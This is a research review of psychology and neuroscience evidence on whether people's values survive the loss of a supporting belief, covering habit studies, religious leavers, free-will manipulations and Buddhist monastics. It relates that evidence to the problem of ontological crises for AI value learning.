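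In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten too much of it, while people who had trained for one day did not. De Wit and colleagues then ran five similar experiments, two of them close copies of Tricomi's, and longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in an outcome's value in any of them. In one experiment, people learned to press pedals to avoid electric shocks to each wrist, then watched the experimenters disconnect one of the electrodes. In another, people pressed for popcorn and M&Ms, about 2,100 times on average in the group with one day of training and about 11,400 times in the group with three. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups cut back on pressing for it by similar amounts. In a faster test at the end, with 27 chances to press for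 each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

De Wit and colleagues' participants sometimes responded for things they no longer wanted, but more training didn't make this more common. De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, or people may be able to override habits when they are paying attention. Later experiments support the second explanation, because habits do show up when researchers force people to respond very quickly. Habits also depend on place. In one field study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but their habit made no difference in a meeting room.

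The evidence has not improved much since. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) failed to detect habits with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people say that their responses felt more automatic, but it didn't make the responses less flexible. Gardner (2024) writes in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour* that outside the laboratory, too, researchers can't rely on finding habits that resist people's goals.

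Someone who does carry on may not be acting from habit. Two research teams who repeated Tricomi's experiment found that most people kept pressing after one day of training, and suggested that the task created habits almost at once. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), they ran a similar experiment with 107 people but used money instead of snacks, so that one response began to lose money rather than earn it. Most people adjusted, whichever group they were in, and those who didn't had often misunderstood the change. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related doubt about an earlier test, because the participants' knowledge of the outcomes could have guided what looked like habit.

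These failures are evidence against the idea that a person's values are mostly cached responses that ignore her current beliefs. So if the woman keeps her promises after losing her faith, it may be because she still values something that keeping them brings about, such as a friend's trust. If she is instead acting on a cached value, we'd expect her to keep her promises most often when she is hurried or distracted and least often when she stops to think.

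### Aversions to harmful acts

Moral choices may involve a similar division. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to switch it to another track, where it will kill one person, but not to push a man into its path to stop it, though one person dies instead of five in both cases. The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposes in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) that people judge an action by the outcome they predict, but also by a value they have attached to the action itself because of its past results. On his account, pushing the man seems worse because pushing people, unlike moving switches, has led to trouble since childhood.

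Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality* (2013) draws the same comparison and adds a *Pavlovian* system, which responds by reflex to signs of reward or punishment, as when someone backs away from something frightening. Such a response doesn't require past experience of the action.

Cushman, Gray and colleagues had already looked for an aversion of this sort in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked volunteers to carry out pretend acts of violence that the volunteers knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. Small blood vessels tighten as part of the response to a threat, and they tightened more in these volunteers than in people who watched the same acts or made nonviolent movements that took about as much effort.

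These acts troubled the volunteers even though they didn't expect anyone to get hurt, so at least one moral response can occur without the belief that would justify it. Concern for the victim also doesn't explain why doing the act had more effect than watching it. But the aversion wasn't strong enough to stop the volunteers from pulling the trigger. It's unclear whether the response was cached or Pavlovian. Few people have ever suffered for shooting someone, so a cached value would have had to spread from other acts, such as hitting.

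Both accounts predict that someone who has lost her faith will still have reactions she no longer endorses. She might feel a jolt when she breaks an oath sworn on the Bible, even though she now thinks the Bible is an ordinary book. If the jolt comes from a cached value, it should weaken as she breaks oaths and nothing bad happens. A Pavlovian response to an angry face needn't weaken at all, because it never depended on her religious beliefs.

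### A common scale of value

The best biological evidence for something like a utility function comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered them different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three of B to it, and the researchers can express every offer in the same unit. They recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the offers, and others in proportion to the value of whatever the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it.

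In 2008 the same two researchers reported that these neurons mostly responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice was on offer. A stable value for each option keeps preferences transitive. In people, Chib and colleagues (2009) found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region, rose with the value placed on food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. In 2020 Ballesta and colleagues showed that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex could bias monkeys' choices. This experiment provided evidence that the activity affects choices, which the probes in *Utility Engineering* could not provide for language models.

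The brain seems to put very different goods on one scale when it compares them, but a common scale doesn't require one stored rule. Daw and colleagues measured activity in their players' ventral striatum, a region many researchers had linked to cached values alone. The activity reflected both cached and planned values, and it reflected planned values more strongly in players whose choices relied more on planning. Several mechanisms may therefore contribute to one total, which the brain works out when it needs to choose.

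The scale isn't fixed, either. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of values available, so the same firing rate can represent a small amount of juice in one session and a large amount in another. A hungry animal also values food differently from a full one. An observer could still fit a utility function by including hunger and the recent range of offers in each outcome, but it would be very different from a table of scores for states of the world.

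If a brain computes a total from several inputs, the woman's loss of faith should lower the total for keeping a promise but still leave her able to choose, as in the earlier example of her four dispositions. Nobody has tested what these neurons do when an animal loses the categories it uses to tell the options apart, which would be closer to de Blanc's case.

### Preferences that people construct

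People's preferences can change with how someone asks about them, which shouldn't happen if each option has a stable value on this scale. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many chose the first but set a higher price on the second. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. When the researchers said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When they said that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did.

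Other choices conflict with the axioms directly. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If u(x) is the utility of £x million and u(0) is zero, the first preference requires u(1) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), so 0.11 × u(1) must be greater than 0.10 × u(5). The second preference requires the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both.

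A defender of utility functions can reply that the outcomes need better descriptions. Perhaps winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain million. People can reasonably care about this, but if an observer may add a new detail whenever a choice doesn't fit, a utility function can represent almost any behaviour. Adding details this way also makes the function less useful for predicting what someone would do in a new situation.

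Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Their answers can still be orderly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price based on the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered more, but nearly everyone offered more for a better bottle of wine than for a lesser one. Later researchers found that such arbitrary numbers had much weaker effects. Still, the experiment shows how an observer could fit a function to people's answers even if the overall level of those answers depended on something irrelevant.

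People also have to work out which options to compare, and values they no longer hold can influence this. In one philosophical example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She rejects the rule against eating meat and dairy together, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she would choose a different lunch.

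If people construct their preferences, there may be no single answer to what the woman values after she loses her faith. At her mother's funeral, a question about a promise may remind her of duties that wouldn't occur to her in a bar. Researchers who asked her before and after she lost her faith would have to keep the wording and the setting the same, or they might mistake an effect of either one for a change in her values.

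### Could feelings encode human values?

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that utility functions leave out conflict within a person, and that this is a more serious problem than inconsistency when they are used to describe what people value. In one test, a child points at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from this would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

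Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The value is encoded, at least in part, by *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of thinking about something. He points out that affect changes with circumstances, as a measure of value should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats short of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that state. Affect also spreads from one thing to another. Someone who is afraid of snakes may refuse to visit a zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest a visit.

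The main difficulty, which Sotala acknowledges, is that wanting and liking are separate enough that one can change without the other. Some interventions reduce an animal's craving for food without reducing its pleasure in eating it. He concentrates on liking because he thinks the values people care about most involve it, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The conjecture is partly a judgement about which desires ought to count, so evidence about the brain couldn't settle it.

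His proposal does suggest how people might cope with an unfamiliar ontology. Psychologists who study emotion have argued that feelings depend on how a person appraises a situation, so very different situations can cause the same feeling. The death of a parent causes sadness, and so might losing the chance to clone oneself, because a person can see both as the loss of something valuable. People could then appraise a new state directly, without needing a map like de Blanc's from every new state to an old one. They would still have to understand the new state well enough to see what they might lose or gain.

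Sotala also gives an example of people deciding how far to apply an old value. American law once gave landowners control of all the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, this would have made every long flight a series of trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew the old rule but not its purpose could not have reasoned this way.

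If affect encodes values, losing a belief shouldn't immediately remove the values. The woman can still think of God, and the thought may still comfort or frighten her. Any feeling that has spread to promises, hymns and her old church is attached to them separately and might last longer. But she may also appraise some of them differently now. If she sees the church as a place where people lied to her, her feeling about it could change from pleasant to unpleasant in a week, without gradual retraining.

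### Inherited values

Like Pope and Turner, Sotala emphasises learning from reward. An evolutionary psychologist thought shard theory left too little room for what people inherit. He pointed out that the *heritability* of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, meaning that genetic differences are associated with a larger share of the differences between people in a population. He would expect heritability to fall if genes only set up a few simple reward circuits and experience did the rest. He also cited evidence that genetic differences affect structure throughout the brain, not just in the regions that deal with reward.

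A neuroscience-minded commenter replied that learning could produce the same rise. Suppose Alice inherits reward circuits that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she doesn't meet any as a child and so doesn't hold them. By forty, after more reading and travel, she has probably come across these ideas and found that they suit her. Her views are then both learned and heritable. Pope guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory is mostly about how genes could have this effect.

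The harder disagreement is over whether genes could make people value a particular concept. Pope and Turner argued that the genome can't easily attach a fear to the concept of death, because each person has to learn that concept and it doesn't form in the same neurons in everyone. The critic answered that this argument would rule out too much. Genes build spines and lungs without a finished one to copy, because evolution keeps the variants that work, and the critic added that genes can also rely on features of the world that every child encounters. Pope agreed that such adaptations exist but said the puzzle is how they work, since a fixed circuit can't easily find a concept in a learned world model.

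Heritability figures can't settle this, because either inherited values or inherited tastes that shape learning could produce them. The critic's point about evolution is stronger, but it shows only that a solution could exist. One solution would be a circuit that responds to something simpler than a concept, such as the sound of crying. That circuit could teach a child to care about other people's distress before she had any concept of a mind.

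A circuit like this would keep working after a change of belief. Suppose the woman becomes a little less reliable after losing her faith, breaks a promise and sees her friend in tears. If she finds the sight unpleasant for inborn reasons, it will strengthen her tendency to keep promises, and her behaviour may recover without any new moral theory. The coin robot has nothing like this to correct it once its makers stop sending rewards. But inheritance doesn't guarantee that a person will keep any particular value. If the woman was devout partly because of an inherited taste for ritual and belonging, she might satisfy that taste just as well in a choir or a political party.

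## What happens to people's values when a supporting belief is lost?

The woman who breaks her promises is invented, so her values can weaken or recover as the example requires. Psychologists have studied real people in roughly her position: people who left a religion, volunteers who read arguments against free will, Buddhist monks and nuns who deny that they have a lasting self, and students whose science lessons contradicted what they believed as children. None of these groups provides a clean test. People who leave a religion may keep some of its beliefs, the volunteers' beliefs shifted only slightly, and nobody measured the monks' and nuns' attitudes before they learned the doctrine.

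### People who leave a religion

More than a billion people worldwide report no religious affiliation. Some never had one, and others left one. In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared a range of thoughts, feelings and behaviour in both groups with those of people who were still religious, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong.

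The Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* reports that people who had left a religion fell between current believers and people who had never belonged, in what Van Tongeren calls a "psychological middle ground". They resembled current believers in their moral attitudes, personal values and even consumer behaviour, though they weren't identical to them. The researchers call this effect *religious residue*. If believers' values rested entirely on their religion, people who left should instead look like those who never belonged.

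According to the science writer Emma Young, the researchers also found that people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Van Tongeren took this as evidence that religion has lingering effects on how people treat others. But Young points out that many people with no religion volunteer too, and that being a volunteer may be an important part of someone's identity in its own right. If so, the habit may have lasted because it never depended much on their faith.

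A middle score also doesn't show how much people changed after leaving religion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that religious people score 60 on a generosity scale, people who were never religious score 40, and people who left religion score 50. If the leavers scored 60 while they still belonged, they have moved halfway towards the never-religious group and may move further. If they already scored 50, perhaps because they were never very devout, they haven't changed. To find out which happened, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they leave.

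This research is also limited as evidence about belief loss because the researchers grouped people by whether they identified with a religion, and a person can stop calling herself a Catholic without giving up everything Catholics believe. *To Hell With the Devil*, a preregistered study of 925 people, found that some negative religious beliefs lingered after people left their religion, so people may keep beliefs they would prefer to lose. If the woman who made the promises has left her church but still half expects punishment after death, that expectation may still partly support her honesty. Her continued honesty would then be weak evidence of what happens when the support is gone.

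Political attitudes seem to change more. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) tested whether residue extended to politics, using eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. In six samples (7,089 people), adults who had left religion reported more liberal attitudes than religious adults. This could mean that liberals are more likely to leave. The other two samples followed people over time, and the researchers concluded that people become more liberal after leaving, but something else, such as going to university or making new friends, could have caused both the loss of religion and the political change.

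A person can change like this without acquiring new values. One reader of Wei Dai's essay on ontological crises imagined a believer who puts avoiding God's displeasure before everything else. If one job carries even a one-in-a-million greater risk of displeasing God than another, she turns it down, whatever it pays. Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so her other preferences almost never decide anything. When she stops believing in God, she no longer sees any such risk, so her other preferences decide every choice. Her friends might think she had become a different person, although she had always wanted the same things. Few believers are this strict, but a weaker form of this priority could explain some of the political shift if people already had liberal sympathies that their religion overruled.

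### Trying to weaken belief in free will

Psychologists can try to weaken a belief for an hour, though they can't take away someone's religion to see what happens. Many of their experiments have targeted belief in free will. Some philosophers, including Saul Smilansky, have argued that losing this belief would destroy the basis for moral behaviour. Others have hoped that losing it would make people less interested in punishment for its own sake.

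Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the first such experiments in 2008. In one, some participants read a passage from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that argued against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention free will. In the other, participants read and thought about a series of statements for or against free will. In both experiments, people who read the arguments against free will believed in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

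Many psychologists then used the same methods and reported that weaker belief in free will made people more aggressive and prejudiced, less helpful, and less keen on retribution. Others reported that it made people feel alienated from themselves or find life less meaningful. If these findings were sound, they would be good evidence that people's values and well-being can depend on a philosophical belief. But several teams failed to reproduce the main results. In 2017, for example, Monroe and colleagues found that weakening the belief had no effect on moral behaviour, blame or decisions about punishment.

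In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. They first checked whether the methods changed people's beliefs. Across 119 experiments, arguments against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person given the arguments then had a weaker belief in free will than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

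The arguments lowered belief in free will only slightly, and the effect seems to fade quickly. It was 0.38 when researchers measured the belief straight away, but 0.21 when participants did another task first. It was only 0.18 in experiments that presented the arguments as a text, without a separate list of statements or a video. Some of the arguments also lowered belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, so even a clear change in behaviour would have been hard to attribute to weaker belief in free will alone.

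Genschow and colleagues then looked at what happened to people's conduct:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (g) | 95 per cent confidence interval | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

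Selective publication may explain why weakening the belief appears to make people behave worse in the first row. Effects tended to be large in small studies and close to zero in large ones, which is common when small studies get published only if they find something. On average, the effect was about 0.6 higher in studies with a standard error of 0.3 than in studies with a standard error of 0.1. When the researchers extended this trend to a study with no sampling error, they estimated an effect of zero for all four outcomes, although they warn that there were too few experiments on the last three for the correction to be reliable.

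They also considered whether the experiments had failed because participants hadn't changed their minds. For antisocial behaviour, the effect was no larger in experiments that had demonstrably weakened the belief than in the others. For cheating, the effect was 0.94 in experiments that had weakened the belief and 0.02 in the others. But three of the four results behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler's original paper, so it provides little independent support for that paper.

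Finally, the researchers examined the *p-values* of 49 significant results of all kinds, including those on gratitude and the meaning of life. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If many of the effects had been real, very small p-values should have been much more common than values just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the distribution was almost flat. The researchers found weak evidence of a real effect somewhere in the set, which usually disappeared when they removed the most significant result. They found no clear evidence against an effect either.

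I'd-rather-not-know readers may take this as proof that values don't depend on a belief in free will.

That would go too far, because the change in belief was so small. If a shift of one standard deviation in the belief moved cheating by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a substantial influence, a shift of 0.29 would move cheating by only about 0.09. An experimenter would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. The experiments count against the large effects that the early papers reported, but they don't show how someone would live after years of sincerely doubting that she was free.

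### Monks and nuns who deny the self

Buddhist monastics in the Tibetan tradition have long studied the teaching that no self persists from one moment to the next, and that people fear death only because they mistakenly believe one does. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that someone who stopped believing in a persisting self should worry less about death and care more about others. Earlier experiments had given some support to the general idea, since people's beliefs about whether the self persists affected how much they gave to charity and how they judged punishment.

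In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared monastics from two Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They asked 520 people how connected they expected to be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). Every monastic answered 0 for five years. They also asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether some core of the self stays the same throughout life.

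They then gave nearly 1,600 people a questionnaire about dying within a year. Four of its items concerned self-annihilation, such as whether death was frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self". In another task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could instead give it to a stranger with the same disease, whom it would help for a period ranging from a month or less to more than five years. The table shows average scores and the share of people who kept the medicine no matter how long it would help the stranger.

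| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
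| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else, but they were also the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up six months of life. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The differences were large, about 1.6 standard deviations for fear and around one for willingness to give up the six months. Thirty Buddhist scholars had said how afraid a good Buddhist ought to be, and their answers averaged 2.23, compared with 5.74 for the monastics.

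The monastics' total scores for fear of death were similar to those of most other groups, so they weren't simply inclined to agree with frightening statements. They also believed in life after death as strongly as the other religious groups did. Their fear didn't seem to decline with age, either. Fear fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points per decade of age among Hindus and Americans, but it didn't reliably decline among the Buddhists.

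Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics believed the doctrine in one sense and not in another. It is as central to their religion as the divinity of Jesus is to Christianity, and 95 per cent of them said they used it to reassure themselves about death. But like everyone else, they can remember their past and imagine their future, and the person in those scenes seems to be them. The researchers point to the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him, and says he was too full of grief to think or speak.

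Buddhist philosophers similarly say that argument can remove a belief in the self that came from philosophy or religious teaching, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of being a self. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't test whether meditation has this effect.

This would explain why the monastics might be as afraid of death as other people, but they were much more afraid. The researchers suggest that the doctrine may have removed the monastics' conviction that they will survive from one life to the next, while leaving their sense of being one person within this life. Death would then be the end of the only self they feel they have, whereas Christians and Hindus can expect an immortal soul to carry on. On this account, changing the belief did affect how the monastics felt, but by removing a comfort rather than the fear itself.

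The study's main weakness is that it compared different people at one time. The monastics differed from the Americans in language, upbringing, wealth and much else, and anxious people may be more likely to enter a monastery. The medicine task was also hypothetical. Some monastics may have thought their own lives would do more good than a stranger's, or may have answered more honestly than the other participants. Nichols and colleagues studied only one Buddhist tradition, so the results may not apply to others.

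### Old intuitions in people who know the science

Science students sometimes add facts to concepts they already have, as when they learn the habits of an unfamiliar animal. At other times, they have to change the concepts themselves. Young children think of matter as whatever they can see or touch, so they don't count air as matter. To learn that air consists of atoms, they need a new idea of what matter is. Some psychologists describe this kind of change as moving a concept to a different branch of an ontology, which makes it the closest thing in ordinary education to ontology replacement.

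In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to childhood theories after people learn scientific ones. They had 65 undergraduates judge 200 statements from ten areas of science as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half the statements had the same answer in the childhood theory and the scientific one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", which is true in both. The other half had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which contradicts what a child would think from watching the sky. If learning had erased the childhood theory, the second kind should have been no harder to judge than the first.

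The students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten areas. Averaged across the areas, they got about 63 per cent of the conflicting statements right and 84 per cent of the others. They were also slower on the conflicting statements, taking 3.77 seconds on average compared with 3.32 for the others. The delay was statistically significant in eight of the ten areas, and it remained in those eight when the researchers counted only correct answers.

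That last check matters because some of the students had probably never learned the science, and people who never replaced their childhood theory can't show whether it survives replacement. The students got only 47 per cent of the conflicting statements about evolution right, which is no better than guessing. The delay on correct answers is better evidence, though it could partly reflect how hard the statements were. The researchers matched the statements for length and grammar, but "Being depressed can make a person sick" may take longer to judge than "Being sneezed on can make a person sick" for reasons unrelated to what children believe.

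In 2012, Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study that tested 150 students on 200 statements of the same kinds, according to Scientific American. They concluded that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", as quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*.

Professional scientists still show signs of intuitive beliefs that they have had years to replace. Biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals, a distinction that most children abandon by the age of eight or nine. Under time pressure, physicists tended to accept claims such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion", which treat natural things as though they had purposes. A 2016 study by Shtulman and Harrington found that science professors, like other people, had difficulty with statements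 on which intuition and science conflict across ten areas, although they did better than non-scientists. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes a memory experiment in which expert physicists watched moving objects vanish. They typically remembered the objects as further along a path that fitted impetus physics, the old idea that a moving thing carries a force inside it, better than Newton's laws.

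In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) warn that these scientists may not have been experts on what the tests covered. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than a lawyer does. Shtulman and Young therefore tried to change how easily people could use the scientific ideas. In one experiment, 100 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter. Between statements, some saw scientific diagrams and others saw everyday scenes, such as a set of barbells before a statement about weight. In another, 138 undergraduates took a lesson that explained the science and corrected common mistakes.

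The scientific diagrams and the lesson both made people more accurate on the conflicting statements, but no faster. If the students had stopped thinking of the childhood answer, they should have become faster too. More likely, both answers still occurred to them, and they had become better at choosing the right one. Brain scans are consistent with this, since people who answer such questions correctly show more activity in regions linked to noticing errors and holding back responses. But those regions could also be active just because the questions are hard. Stronger evidence comes from people with Alzheimer's disease, who often lose the ability to hold back a response. They return to the older ideas even when they have plenty of time.

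These studies are about beliefs and concepts, not values, so they don't show whether a student who learns that plants are alive becomes more reluctant to pull one up. But they do suggest that a person who learns a new ontology usually keeps the old one, so she can still think of the things she valued in the old terms.

### Do people patch their ontology?

Wei Dai had suggested something similar in the essay that introduced his coin robot. He wrote that in everyday life people divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and treat all three as basic. In this model, another person's pain works like a label attached to that person. Selfishness is easy, because it only requires treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. Physics contains no such labels, so a person who truly based her world model on physics would have to work out which movements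 of particles were pains and which of those pains were hers.

Wei Dai thought that people avoid translating their values into the terms of physics. They keep their everyday ontology and values, and add rules of thumb for using physics when they need it. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a chip and then comfort her son without working out what his sadness is in terms of particles. Wei Dai considered this rather clever, since it gives people most of the practical benefits of physics.

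The experiments on science learning support the first half of this claim, that the old ontology stays in use. They fit less well with the idea of a separate set of rules that people consult only on special occasions. When people are asked whether air has weight, the old answer seems to interfere with the scientific one, even for professors, which shouldn't happen if the two were neatly separated. People appear to have two overlapping ways of seeing the same thing, and the situation affects which one they use. Shtulman and Young mention that medical settings lead people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, while religious settings lead similar people to think of it as a spiritual change.

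Wei Dai's account also explains part of what Nichols and colleagues found. The monastics learned a theory with no lasting self in it, but went on treating one future person as themselves. If the patch had left everything else alone, though, they should have been no more afraid of death than other people. If the researchers' explanation is right, the doctrine changed only part of their old ontology, and the mixture was more frightening than either the ordinary view or the complete Buddhist one.

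Wei Dai didn't expect patching to work forever. It might fail if people could copy themselves, or merge their minds into groups with no clear boundaries, because the label "self" would no longer refer to one thing. Some of his readers thought he was worrying about nothing, since applying morality isn't a daily struggle. Another reader disagreed with them, asking when a fetus begins to feel pain that matters, and which animals do. In such cases, people already have to decide where an everyday label applies, because its ordinary meaning doesn't settle the question.

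He also took seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate our values into the terms of physics, because evolution put our everyday picture of the world together piece by piece. In that case, some people's feeling that nothing matters may be justified. Readers offered a few cases of people who had been affected by a change of view. One said that two members of the forum had developed such compassion for suffering animals that they wanted to exterminate nearly all of them. If that is accurate, their compassion survived the change and grew until it led them to a conclusion that most people who care about animals would find appalling.

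Another reader described losing the belief that the universe had a meaning. The reader became depressed, saw no point in existing, and was surprised that something that seemed so trivial could do so much damage. After about two weeks, the reader worked out what had gone wrong and concluded that people care about things because their genes and brains make them care, and that this is enough. Two years later, the reader loved life and thought the new view was better than the old one. This is one person's memory, and people who never recovered from a similar crisis are less likely to have joined the discussion.

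## Which of the two models does the human evidence bear on?

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* calls a believer's loss of faith "a clear example" of a human ontological crisis. Wei Dai thought it hardly counted as one. A believer might divide the world into gods, herself, other people and inanimate matter. When she stops believing, she loses only the gods, and she can describe the new world in her old vocabulary by setting their number to zero. Wei Dai considered this a small change compared with coming to see the world as particles, where people are no longer basic objects.

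His argument works well for an explicit utility function that scores several things separately. Suppose the believer's function gives her points for pleasing God and for helping her friends. If there is no God, the function still gives every state a score. She can't earn points for pleasing God, but helping a friend is worth as much as before. Only one of her goals is obsolete, like the child's goal of pleasing Father Christmas, although the wiki entry describes her old goals as "obsolete and maybe even nonsense".

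One of Wei Dai's readers thought it was much harder to deal with discovering that something isn't real than that it isn't fundamental. A person can in principle describe anything real that she values in terms of physics, however long the description, but if what she values isn't real, there is nothing to describe. This may well make losing belief in God more painful than learning about atoms. But that difference is about how much a person loses, whereas de Blanc's problem is that the agent can't work out what it has lost.

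### When "good" means "commanded by God"

Wei Dai's argument is weaker for a believer who thinks that God's commands are what make things good. Readers of the essay *Which values are stable under ontology* argued about such a person, and one of them, Thane Ruthenis, compared her to a boy whose mother promised to bake a cake but was too busy to do it. The boy has less to enjoy than he expected, but he still likes cake and might bake one himself. In the same way, Ruthenis thought, someone who stops believing in God learns that the world contains less of what she values, but her values stay the same.

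Another reader pointed out that the missing cake doesn't affect the worth of anything else in the boy's life. But if the believer defines a good act as one that God commands, and there is no God, then no act is good. Her utility function can still handle this by giving every act a score of zero. The reader imagined a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences and then learns that nothing in its universe can have any. The robot's goal is still well defined, but it no longer guides the robot, and the robot has no other goals.

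The same reader also argued that a theist already defines "world" in terms of God. If so, the believer's list consisted of a creator and the things he made, including people with souls and God-given duties, rather than gods, herself, other people and matter. She can't cross out the creator and keep the rest, because every other entry refers to him. Her old function can't score a world without God at zero, because she can't describe that world until she forms new ideas of a person and a duty, which is ontology replacement.

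Ruthenis replied that a believer who lost her faith would then look for things to value in the world as she now saw it. He also thought her divine-command values had been instrumental all along, since she valued honesty only because God told her to. His opponent said that this was a different agent in the same body, because a committed believer can't imagine herself without her faith and wouldn't recognise the later unbeliever as her successor. Ruthenis answered that religions encourage people to think this way, and that the believer's view counts for little if the unbeliever later disagrees.

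Both descriptions fit a believer who rebuilds her life after losing her faith, so it would help to know what guided the rebuilding. If she comforts a crying child the day after she loses her faith, before she has formed a new theory of goodness, then something besides God's commands was already motivating her. Someone with only her definition of "good" would have had no reason to comfort the child. Her definition was a theory about her values, and losing it need not have left her without any values. Wei Dai's argument therefore fails for a believer whose motives really match her definition, but a person can sincerely profess that definition even if her motives don't match it.

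### Has anyone gone through a true replacement?

The human cases differ in what people stopped believing, and in whether they could still think in the old terms afterwards.

| Human case | What changed | Were the old terms still usable? | Were values measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments against free will | Confidence in a belief, by a small amount | Yes | Most experiments compared two groups after the change |
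| Leaving a religion | Often, belief that something valued exists | Usually | Political attitudes, in two samples |
| Tibetan monastics | Professed belief in a lasting self | Yes | No |
| Learning science | Sometimes the kinds of thing that exist | Yes | No |

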